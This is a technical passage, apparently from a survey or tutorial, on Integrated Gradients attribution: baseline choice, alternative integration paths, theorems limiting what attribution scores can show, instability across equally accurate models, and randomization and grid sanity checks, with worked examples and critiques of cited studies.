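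XRAI ranks whole regions of an image by their IG scores, and it runs IG with both a black and a white baseline. A pixel close to one baseline in brightness is far from the other, so every pixel can get a nonzero score from at least one of them. However, the combined map mixes the effect of changing a black image into the input with the effect of changing a white image into it.

The same thing happens when IG is applied inside a model. *LIG* (2026) uses IG to measure how much each token's vector contributes to every other token within a layer of a transformer. One of its baselines is the receiving token's own vector, which makes that token's contribution to itself zero by construction. LIG therefore has to estimate this contribution separately, using a zero baseline.

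### What each baseline assumes

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that choosing a baseline requires an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. The last column of the table follows from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

| Baseline | What "missing" means | What scores zero regardless of the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero or black | The value is 0 | Black pixels |
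| Blurred copy of the input | Fine detail is gone | Pixels in evenly coloured areas |
| Average input | The value is typical | Features at their average |
| Padding or mask token | There is no word here | Tokens left in place |
| Matched counterfactual input | The other case holds | Everything the two inputs share |
| Distribution of inputs | The value could be any from the data | Only features that never vary |

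The zero baseline in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) is a grey image rather than a black one, probably because the classifiers receive pixel values rescaled around an average.

Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. These baselines can also miss important features. For example, blurring barely changes a large patch of even colour, so the middle of a big black beetle may score close to zero with a blurred baseline as well. In tabular data, the average row may describe something that doesn't exist, such as a flat with 1.6 bathrooms.

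For text, a common baseline replaces every embedding with zeros. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses it to find which words in a prompt lead a model to treat the prompt as a test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information. Its model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in words hidden behind a mask token. The mask therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", which is a good reason to use it as a baseline. The paper also describes the line from mask to word as "a path of states the model was trained on", but the training it reports covers only the two ends of the line.

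We can also replace just part of a prompt. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), which studies models that take both text and pictures, replaces the user's words with padding and the picture with a black image but keeps the surrounding template. The scores then measure the effect of adding the words and the picture to the template. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the prompt and keeps the text generated so far. A positive score then means the prompt token pushes the model towards the completion it is producing.

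A matched counterfactual baseline narrows the question further, to the effect of the parts that differ from the input. If the input is "The Colosseum is in" and the baseline is "The Louvre is in", only the landmark can receive a nonzero score, even though the model might not name a city without the words "is in". For images, *GANMEX* uses a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to explain why a classifier chose one class rather than another specific class.

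Expected gradients averages over a distribution of baselines, usually the training data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

Here x′ is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so each sample needs only one gradient, taken a fraction α of the way from x′ to x. The scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the training data.

Expected gradients can give different attributions from IG with the average input as the baseline. Suppose a model's risk score is the square of the difference between a patient's temperature and 37 °C. Half the patients in the training data are at 36 °C and half at 38 °C, so all of them have a risk score of 1. For a new patient at 37 °C, IG with the average baseline gives temperature an attribution of 0, because the patient's temperature equals the average. Expected gradients gives −1, because the patient's risk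 score is 1 lower than that of every patient in the training data.

Expected gradients avoids picking a single baseline, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that it often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that random baselines also make the attribution map change from run to run, although using more samples reduces this variation.

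### The case against neglecting the baseline

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) argues that most explanation methods ignore the baseline and are imprecise or wrong as a result. One method it criticizes is ODAM, which multiplies the values in a hidden layer of an object detector by their gradients. This amounts to one-step IG with a baseline of zeros in that layer, and possibly no image produces those zeros. The criticism is fair, because a user of ODAM can't say which input the prediction is compared with.

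Cui and Fan also reject the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to pick a baseline whose output is near zero. With such a baseline, the scores add up to roughly the model's output, which makes them easier to interpret. But an object detector also outputs the coordinates of a box around each object, and it draws boxes even on a black image. Cui and Fan therefore let the user choose any input as the baseline and explain only the difference between the two outputs. Completeness supports this choice because it holds whatever the baseline's output is. Their default is still an all-zero image, on the grounds that people and models both process pixel values relative to zero, though the black beetle is a counterexample to that reasoning.

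Their way of evaluating methods is much weaker. They dismiss tests that remove features, arguing that a couple would have no child without the man, so a removal test would credit him with the whole child. This example has the same structure as the product function x₁ × x₂. The removal effect is a bad measure of the man's share, but it correctly shows that he was necessary.

Cui and Fan rank methods by "attribution error", the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′). On 1,194 photographs, the error for the predicted class probability was 0.98 for ODAM, 0.27 for their version of IG on the same layer and 0.03 for IG on a later layer. But a method that assigned the entire difference to the top-left pixel would have an error of zero. The measure shows whether the numerical integration has converged, but it doesn't show whether the scores went to the right features. Cui and Fan also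 concede that the comparison isn't strictly appropriate, because ODAM has a different baseline. Their argument for stating the baseline is sound, but these numbers don't support it.

### What happens between the baseline and the input

IG also depends on how the model behaves at points that may not resemble any real input. An image partway between black and a photograph is just a darker photograph, but a vector partway between zero and a word's embedding usually isn't the embedding of any word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that artefacts of the network dominate on such paths and concludes that IG "performs poorly for LLMs". It used a zero baseline and scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, which discards the signs. Its results therefore don't show how well IG does with a mask token or a matched prompt as the baseline, or with the usual signed sums.

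Kapishnikov and colleagues built a function of two pixels to show how much points far from the input can affect IG's scores. The output is 1 when both pixels have brightness 127. At every other point of a 20-by-20 grid it is a random number of at most 0.5, with smooth interpolation in between. A small change to either pixel at the peak therefore flips the prediction, yet for some draws of the random numbers IG gives one of the two pixels a score of zero. Completeness fixes the sum of the two scores, but the random values between black and the peak determine how that sum is divided. In real images, they found scores summed over larger regions more reliable than the scores of single pixels.

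Flat stretches of the path, where the output hardly changes, can also distort the scores. Completeness requires the contributions from a flat stretch to add up to almost zero across all pixels, but one pixel's score can still rise by 5 while another's falls by 5.

Miglani and colleagues measured how large these cancelling contributions are on 2,500 ImageNet photographs, using three classifiers and 200 steps from the grey baseline. For each image, they found the point on the path where the logit of the labelled class had completed 90 percent of its rise. They computed IG scores separately for the parts of the path before and after this point. In the table, the size of a set of scores is the sum of their absolute values.

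| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the path needed for 90% of the rise | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| Size of the later scores relative to the earlier ones | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Similarity of full IG to the earlier scores | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of full IG to the later scores | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

Similarity here is the cosine, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern. The later part of the path accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but it affects the final map more than the earlier part does. The plain gradient returns zero in a flat region. IG avoids this problem, but its result still includes any noise in the gradients there.

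Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the scores from before the 90 percent point, which add up to 90 percent of the change in output. To test it, Miglani and colleagues replaced pixels with the baseline value, once from the top of the ranking down and once from the bottom up, and measured the gap between the two output curves. The gap was 11 to 17 percent larger for Split IG than for full IG, so its ranking separated influential pixels from unimportant ones somewhat better. Adding slight noise to the image also changed Split IG's scores less. The researchers advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting an IG map.

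Explaining a probability instead of a logit can also reduce the noise. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, multiplies the gradient of the target logit by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor approaches zero as p approaches 1, but it is largest at p = 0.5, so it reduces the noise least if the output levels off there.

### Other paths and weightings

Every path from the same baseline gives the same total, so a new path only changes how that total is divided among the features. *Guided Integrated Gradients* moves the features with the smallest gradients first, which keeps the path away from steep, noisy regions. Sarpong and Commey describe the opposite order. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so it changes the baseline as well as the path. Manifold methods aim to make every intermediate image look realistic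 by moving through the internal representation of an image generator. They need this second trained model, and its errors can affect the scores.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses singular value decomposition to break the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns ranked by strength. Its path adds the strongest patterns first, so large shapes tend to appear before fine texture.

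Kim and colleagues show cleaner-looking maps and also test the improvement by changing the pixels. In their main test, they inserted pixels in order of attribution, deleted pixels in the same order, and subtracted the model's average confidence during deletion from its average confidence during insertion. On ImageNet with the ResNet18 classifier, spectral IG scored 0.342, blur IG 0.312, guided IG 0.251 and plain IG 0.159. Two manifold methods scored 0.150 and 0.160, so their more elaborate paths gave no real improvement over the straight line on this test. Spectral IG scored highest in seven of nine combinations of dataset and classifier. In a separate test on the small images of CIFAR-10, they removed the half of the pixels that each method ranked highest and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy fell furthest with spectral IG, to about 30 percent.

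A smaller experiment in the appendix, on 500 ImageNet images, varies the baseline.

| Baseline | Plain IG | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Average colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG scores 0.189 higher than plain IG with a black baseline, but only 0.010 higher with a blurred one. With an average-colour baseline, guided IG leads. A better baseline can therefore give plain IG most of what it would gain from the new path, at least for this classifier, though spectral IG depends less on the choice of baseline. On text, with the same settings, spectral IG scored below plain IG in three of four comparisons.

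*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight line but changes the weighting by averaging IG over baselines sampled between the original baseline and the input. If the sampling is uniform, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point on the line by α, which rises from 0 at the original baseline to 1 at the input.

They evaluated their method by adding random noise to the gradients of three simple functions, each with three variables, not by intervening on a trained model or judging how the maps look. The variance of the scores fell to about a third of IG's, as their theory predicts. But the weighting also shrinks the scores. For a constant gradient, it halves the score but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 58 percent of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15 percent relative to the score.

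The weighting is also heaviest at the end of the path, where Miglani and colleagues found the flat, noisy stretches. In the previous section's one-feature example, where the output rises only in the first half of the path, path-sampled IG gives x a score of ¼ instead of 1. The scores no longer satisfy completeness in the usual sense, because they add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output along the path.

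### Reporting and varying the baseline

Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as correct behaviour. They consider it a fault only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or present scores that depend on it as the one true answer. Their checklist asks for the baseline (or the distribution and the number of samples), the path and the number of steps. For images, it helps to say what the baseline looks like, since a zero baseline can be black or grey.

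The next step is to repeat the analysis with another defensible baseline. Šarčević and Frid (2026) did this in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models in Depression*, which studies a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity. They used IG to rank the 19 recording channels in data from 140 people, half of them patients. The rankings changed little when they replaced the zero baseline with a second one.

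How much this proves depends on the second baseline, which the paper describes in two ways. The methods section describes random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, while the results section describes a separate baseline for each subject. If it was noise, the check was fairly weak, because the researchers had standardised each channel to a mean of about zero, which centred the noise on the first baseline.

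Checking a conclusion against two baselines that differ in a way that matters to the user is a harder test. For the flat, floor area and bathrooms both raise the price whether the baseline is the city average or the building average, so that conclusion holds. Floor area matters most only when the baseline is the city average, so that claim needs to name the baseline.

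## What an attribution score alone cannot establish

IG scores explain a difference from a baseline, but people who read attributions often want to know something else, such as whether a modest change to a feature would change this prediction. In a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, using the scores to answer such questions may be no more accurate than guessing. Their theorem covers every method whose scores are complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

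### Scores as evidence in a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output does not respond to feature i as long as the input stays near x, and the alternative is that it does. A test is any rule that uses the attribution scores to decide between the two, such as "the output responds if the score is above 0.1". The rule may use the scores of all the features and may involve chance.

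A rule's sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of the same name) is the probability that it answers "responds" when the output does respond. Its specificity is the probability that it answers "does not respond" when the output doesn't. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst, because a user who has only the scores can't tell which model they came from.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "responds" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1, so a rule beats guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. By the theorem, no rule based on complete and linear scores can do this.

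The theorem applies to model classes flexible enough to combine any of the competing behaviours near the input with compensating behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because their slopes are the same everywhere.

### Three functions with one score

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. In that case, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), whatever the slope at x. The three functions below all have f(0) = 0 at the baseline and f(2) = 1 at the input.

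| Function | Slope at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.1 | IG score at x = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x/2 | ½ (rising) | 1.05 | 1 |
| x − ReLU(x − 1) | 0 (flat) | 1 | 1 |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | −1 (falling) | 0.9 | 1 |

A rule that receives only the score must treat all three functions the same way. Suppose it returns "responds" with probability q when the score is 1. The rising function limits its sensitivity to at most q, and the flat function limits its specificity to at most 1 − q, so their sum can't exceed 1. The falling function shows that the score also can't establish the direction of the response.

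With several features, the proof also needs linearity. We can add to any model f a function h of feature i alone that is zero at both the baseline and the input x but has any slope we choose at x. By linearity, the scores for f + h are the scores for f plus the scores for h. IG gives the other features a score of zero for h, since h does not depend on them, and it gives feature i the change in h from the baseline to x, which is also zero. The new model therefore has the same prediction and the same scores at x as f, even though its slope in feature i can be completely different. SHAP usually compares the input with a distribution of baselines, so for SHAP, h must average to zero over that distribution.

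### From the worst case to trained networks

An attribution can have the opposite sign from the slope at the input even if nobody trained the model to have a compensating bump between the baseline and the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens at least a quarter of the time for models drawn at random from a simple family of polynomials. Their proof gives a rate of about 0.286 and tacitly assumes that the baseline distribution has a mean of zero.

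How often the IG score and the slope have opposite signs depends on the family of functions and the baseline. Suppose the functions are polynomials a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ whose coefficients are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With the input at 1 and a single baseline at 0, the IG score is the sum of the coefficients, while the slope is a₁ + 2a₂ + … + naₙ. These have opposite signs for about 10 percent of quadratics, and the rate approaches one in six as the degree grows. Wrong signs are therefore fairly common even in functions that weren't constructed to produce them, but the rate isn't always a quarter.

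Neither calculation involves a trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, some tabular and some images, and examined the attributions at twenty examples. One task was recourse, where the user wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to move the output in the desired direction. The other was spurious feature detection, where the user wants to know whether the output near a given example responds to a feature it shouldn't depend on.

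On tabular data, methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, tended to do better than IG and SHAP. On images, the results were close to chance. Twenty examples is a small sample, but each dataset had ten retrained networks, so one odd network is unlikely to have produced the pattern. The image results suggest that the problem is not only the choice between IG and the gradient.

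### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly to solve it. The user picks a feature, a range of changes to it and the smallest change in output that counts as a response. The user then runs the model on inputs within that range and compares the outputs. For the three functions in the table, two runs each are enough. Moving x from 1.9 to 2.1 raises the first output from 0.95 to 1.05, leaves the second at 1 and lowers the third from 1.1 to 0.9.

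The number of model runs needed to test a feature directly depends on the question. If all other features keep their values, trying five values of one feature takes five runs. But a user may want to know whether the output responds to the feature anywhere in a neighbourhood where the other features vary too. Trying every combination of five values per feature takes 125 runs with three features and almost ten million with ten. In general, the number of runs needed for a guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of features. IG needs at most a few hundred gradients to score all the features of an image at once, which is why people accept a less direct answer.

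Even many runs of a model can't guarantee its output on untested inputs unless there is a limit on how fast that output can change. Without a limit, the output could change by any amount between two neighbouring test points.

### How far the theorem reaches

The score of 1 for the flat function correctly explains why the output is higher than at the baseline, and the theorem does not affect that explanation. It is a mistake, however, to use the score to predict what would happen if the feature moved from 2 to 2.1.

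The user can answer that second question with the gradient in cases where IG isn't enough. If the model is linear throughout the neighbourhood the user cares about, the gradient shows whether the output responds and in which direction. A ReLU network is linear as long as the change doesn't switch any of its ReLUs on or off. All three functions in the table are linear above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 distinguishes their responses to any change that keeps x above 1. For larger changes, the gradient can still fail because of saturation, as it does for the flat function.

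*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), states this limit in general terms. The paper starts with all the models a user considers possible and keeps those that make the observed prediction at x. The explanation then rules out some of these models. The paper calls the explanation informative if, with some positive probability, the models that remain can produce fewer patterns of outputs on a random sample of other inputs than the models that were possible before the explanation.

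By this definition, the gradient is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, and even for those whose slopes have a fixed upper limit. For any finite sample, we can bend a function in a tiny region around x to give it any permitted gradient there, without changing its output at any sampled point. Günther and colleagues give the example of linear functions with tiny wiggles. The gradient and one prediction fully determine an exactly linear function, but if the function may have wiggles, the gradient at x may reflect a wiggle rather than the function's overall slope.

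We can learn more from an attribution score if we know the model belongs to a restricted class. The gradient is informative if we also know that it can't change faster than a fixed rate. SHAP is informative for decision trees of bounded depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. "Informative" is a weak standard here, since an explanation meets it even if it only narrows down the model's possible behaviour in a tiny region around x.

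For IG with one feature, the score divided by the distance from the baseline is the average slope between the baseline and the input. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, the slope at the input differs from that average by at most β times half the distance. In the table, the average slope is ½ and the distance is 2. If we knew that β was 0.4, we could conclude that the slope at the input is at least 0.1, which would rule out the flat and falling functions. For a large network, though, a guaranteed β is hard to get and may be too large to be useful.

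Some researchers have responded to the theorem by giving up its two axioms, completeness and linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method for large models that deliberately satisfies neither, and cites the theorem as a main reason for the design. Another response is to learn which parts to mask. The theorem doesn't cover methods that drop the axioms, but their scores can still be unreliable. The gradient, for example, isn't complete, yet it is uninformative for rich model classes.

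### Equally accurate models that disagree

People also use attributions to draw conclusions about the data rather than about one particular model, for instance to identify the main risk factors for a disease. It then matters whether the scores would be the same for another model trained on the same data.

Suppose two features always have the same value in the data. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then make identical predictions on every example, so the training data give no basis for choosing between them. With a zero baseline, IG gives x₁ all the credit for the first function, x₂ all the credit for the second and each feature half the credit for the third, and each attribution is correct for its model.

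Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features. They start from the overall importance of each feature in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over a dataset. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure might produce.
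- It is complete if it decides every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of IG, which is about sums.)

They assume that for any two features in a correlated group, one model gives more importance to the first and another, about equally good model gives more to the second. They call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The proof starts with a complete ranking, which has to put one of the two features first, say x₁. Stability requires the same order for the model that relies more on x₂. But a ranking faithful to that model has to put x₂ first, so a ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

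The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its premise. If two models rank a pair of features differently, no single ranking can match both, whether or not the features are correlated. Correlation matters because it makes such disagreements likely. Caraker and colleagues prove that these disagreements must occur if the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure is random and has no built-in preference between them. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, so experiments are needed to measure how often good models disagree in practice.

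On a dataset of breast tumour measurements, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with XGBoost, a method that builds a sequence of decision trees. Two measures of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the importance ranking flipped between random seeds 48 percent of the time, close to the maximum of 50 percent. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2 percent of the time, because one of them matters clearly more to the models. On loan data from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, even though age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Strong correlation therefore makes a ranking unstable only if the features are also about equally important.

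Part of the instability in the tumour data arose because each seed also used a different split into training and test data. Under that setup, 162 of the 435 pairs of features had flip rates above 10 percent, compared with 102 when only the seed varied. If XGBoost uses all the rows and columns for every tree, its training is deterministic, so all 50 models trained on the same data give the same ranking. Even then, training on different subsets of the rows made 45 pairs unstable.

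Attributions were less consistent for neural networks. Across 20 networks trained on the tumour data, 380 of the 435 pairs were unstable. Because SHAP values for networks are estimated from random samples, Caraker and colleagues also recomputed them 20 times for a single network. Only 47 pairs were unstable in that check, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 XGBoost models on each, and report instability in 68 percent of them. The survey counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of correlated features had a flip rate above 10 percent, although the paper's introduction describes the instability as the "most important feature" changing. Datasets with more features have more chances to meet this criterion, and 93 percent of those with at least 20 features did, compared with 35 percent of the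 rest. The paper calls the 68 percent a conservative lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every borderline pair. But using only 20 models can also produce false alarms. If 5 percent of models rank a pair the other way, that pair has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold in a sample of 20. A dataset with 30 such pairs would be counted as unstable about 90 percent of the time if the pairs were independent.

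The disagreements can matter to individuals. In a simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, 43 percent of 6,602 rejected applicants had a different top reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

Attribution maps for medical signals vary in a similar way. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify electrocardiograms, trained on the same data with different random seeds. All of them were accurate, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The study mentions implementation invariance, but the low correlation doesn't violate that axiom, because equally accurate networks can compute different functions. Their outputs can differ on any input, and their gradients can differ even where their outputs agree. The low correlation is a good reason not to treat one network's map as a discovery about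 the heart, but it doesn't show that the map is wrong about that network.

The same distinction limits the theorem of Caraker and colleagues. A bank that has deployed one model can have a ranking that is faithful and complete for that model, and a rejected applicant is entitled to the reasons that applied in that model. Stability becomes important when the bank retrains the model, or when a scientist wants to generalise beyond it. (Caraker and colleagues also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved completeness and linearity "cannot coexist". They do coexist in IG and SHAP, and the theorem is about what such scores can't reveal.)

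To generalise beyond one model, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting features as tied when the average can't separate them. Averaging 25 models lowered the flip rate for the two measures of tumour size to 30 percent, from 45 percent with single models. They report zero flips with averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so they were probably comparing the same average with itself. An average over models also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and it may not match any model in use.

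Agreement among accurate models still wouldn't prove that a feature is associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Suppose one sensor records a patient's true signal plus electrical interference, and a second sensor records only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. If the readings are 3 and 2, the output is 1, and IG with a zero baseline gives the sensors scores of 3 and −2. Gradients and SHAP also give the second sensor a nonzero score. Removing that sensor would make the predictions worse, but a doctor who took its score as a sign of disease would be mistaken, because it records only interference.

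## Testing attributions against randomized models and known answers

For the small functions in the previous sections, we could work out what each feature does and compare the scores with that. Nobody can do this for a large trained network, so researchers have looked for cases where they know at least part of the right answer, or know that the answer should change.

### Destroying what the network has learned

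An edge detector marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that its pictures look strikingly like some attribution maps, so a map can look convincing and contain no information about the network. Their main test randomizes the weights:

1. Compute the attribution map for an image with the trained network.
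2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. A separate test shuffles the training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorize over 95 percent of the shuffled labels, although these networks did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared these networks' attribution maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

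The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional image networks, weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the results into a coarse heatmap. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed the same however many layers were randomized. When the model was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

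IG and gradient times input had mixed results. In a map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still recognizable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores before and after randomization also stayed high. (It is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.) But when they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Someone looking at the unsigned map could therefore mistake a randomized network for the trained one.

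### Why the outline survives

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the input, and randomizing the weights changes only the gradient. IG has the same structure, with x − x′ in place of x. Bright pixels therefore tend to get large positive or negative scores in any network, and with a black baseline, black pixels always get zero.

In a note about an earlier version of the randomization study, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) measured how much this matters on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They compared IG maps from the trained and randomized networks in three ways.

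| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, without the black pixels | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | 0.0 |

Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit are black, so both maps have zeros in the same places. These shared zeros alone would give two otherwise unrelated maps a correlation of about 0.98. The remaining 0.4 comes from the brightness of the other pixels. Sundararajan and Taly got almost the same value, 0.42, by multiplying the images by random numbers. They stress that their reply shows only that the test had not proved IG untrustworthy, not that IG is trustworthy.

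Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed IG with and without the factor x − x′. For an image classifier, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomized layer on, while those with the factor still showed the image. They repeated the test with BERT, an early transformer language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The typical similarity between token scores before and after randomization was close to zero, with or without the factor. Positive and negative terms cancel when the scores within a token are summed, and an embedding has no visible outline to preserve. The averages cover only ten examples, but the factor's effect on images also follows from the formula.

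Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to look at both versions, but the version without the factor no longer satisfies completeness, so it measures something different. The surviving outline is not an error in IG, because a pixel that is black in both the input and the baseline contributes nothing to the difference in output, whether the network is trained or random. However, it is a mistake to treat the outline as evidence of what the network learned.

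### Objections to the test

In a picture with a single centred object, a trained network and an untrained one may both respond mostly to that object, in which case similar maps would be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed tasks in which the two networks should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation did change with training, and in the pairs of photographs they highlighted only the relevant one.

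This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights. But the evidence is mainly example maps, the kind of evidence Adebayo and colleagues warned about. Passing the test also doesn't fix the method's other faults, such as its inability to show negative influence.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the model is randomized. They found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient and IG on this test, but substantially better on one that blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures the drop in the prediction.

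Noisy attribution maps score well on the randomization test because it counts low similarity between the maps from before and after randomization as success. Similarity is often measured with the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch and depends on the covariance between them. Two maps of unrelated random noise have an expected covariance of zero, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which improves their score.

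A partly randomized network also keeps some of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't respond to it either, whatever the weights above them, so a correct attribution for that pixel must stay at zero. Skip connections carry part of the signal around each layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of a network with such connections, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the old ones, so a correct attribution map would not have changed completely.

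Strong activations also tend to remain influential when the weights above them are randomized. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the layer above gets random, normally distributed weights, the less active group has the larger total effect only about 6 percent of the time.

Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two changes to the randomization test. One reduces noise by averaging over several samples. The other measures how much more complex the maps become after randomization, instead of comparing them pixel by pixel. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates methods on remote-sensing images, computes this second measure as (C_random − C_trained) / C_trained, where C is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. A histogram ignores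 position, so the score would be zero if randomization moved the highlighted region from a ship to the water but left the values the same.

*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original test and its two repaired versions to Grad-CAM on three convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's scores were all zero or very small and had no significant relation to the networks' accuracy. Low scores are supposed to be good, but rather than conclude that Grad-CAM is nearly perfect, the paper concludes that these tests are unsuitable for it.

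Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only as a yes-or-no test, which seems right. If the signed scores stay the same on a task where the trained and random networks must rely on different parts of the input, the method can't show what training taught the network. If the scores change, they depend on the weights in some way, but they may still be wrong, since the output of a random number generator seeded with the weights would change too.

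### Regions that cannot reach the output

A stricter test needs inputs for which the right attribution is at least partly known. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged photographs in two-by-two grids. Each photograph went through the network separately and had its own classification head, so the other three could not affect its score. Any attribution for that score outside that photograph's quarter of the grid was therefore an error. Two opposite corners always showed the same class, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network uses it.

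Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method, using two convolutional networks and photographs that the networks classified with at least 99 percent confidence. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter of each map. This share would be 25 percent if a map spread positive attribution evenly.

The gradient, gradient times input, IG and guided backpropagation were nearly perfect. Grad-CAM at its usual layer often highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It averages gradients over the whole grid to get one weight per channel, then applies that weight everywhere, so it highlights a disconnected dog along with the connected one. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, also highlighted disconnected regions. Pixels visible in the same mask share credit for the output, and 1,000 random masks were too few to separate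 their effects.

Gradient methods pass this test easily because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, which is also why IG satisfies the dummy axiom. Guided backpropagation passes too, even though it failed the randomization test. The grids also can't show whether a method picks out the right pixels within the connected photograph.

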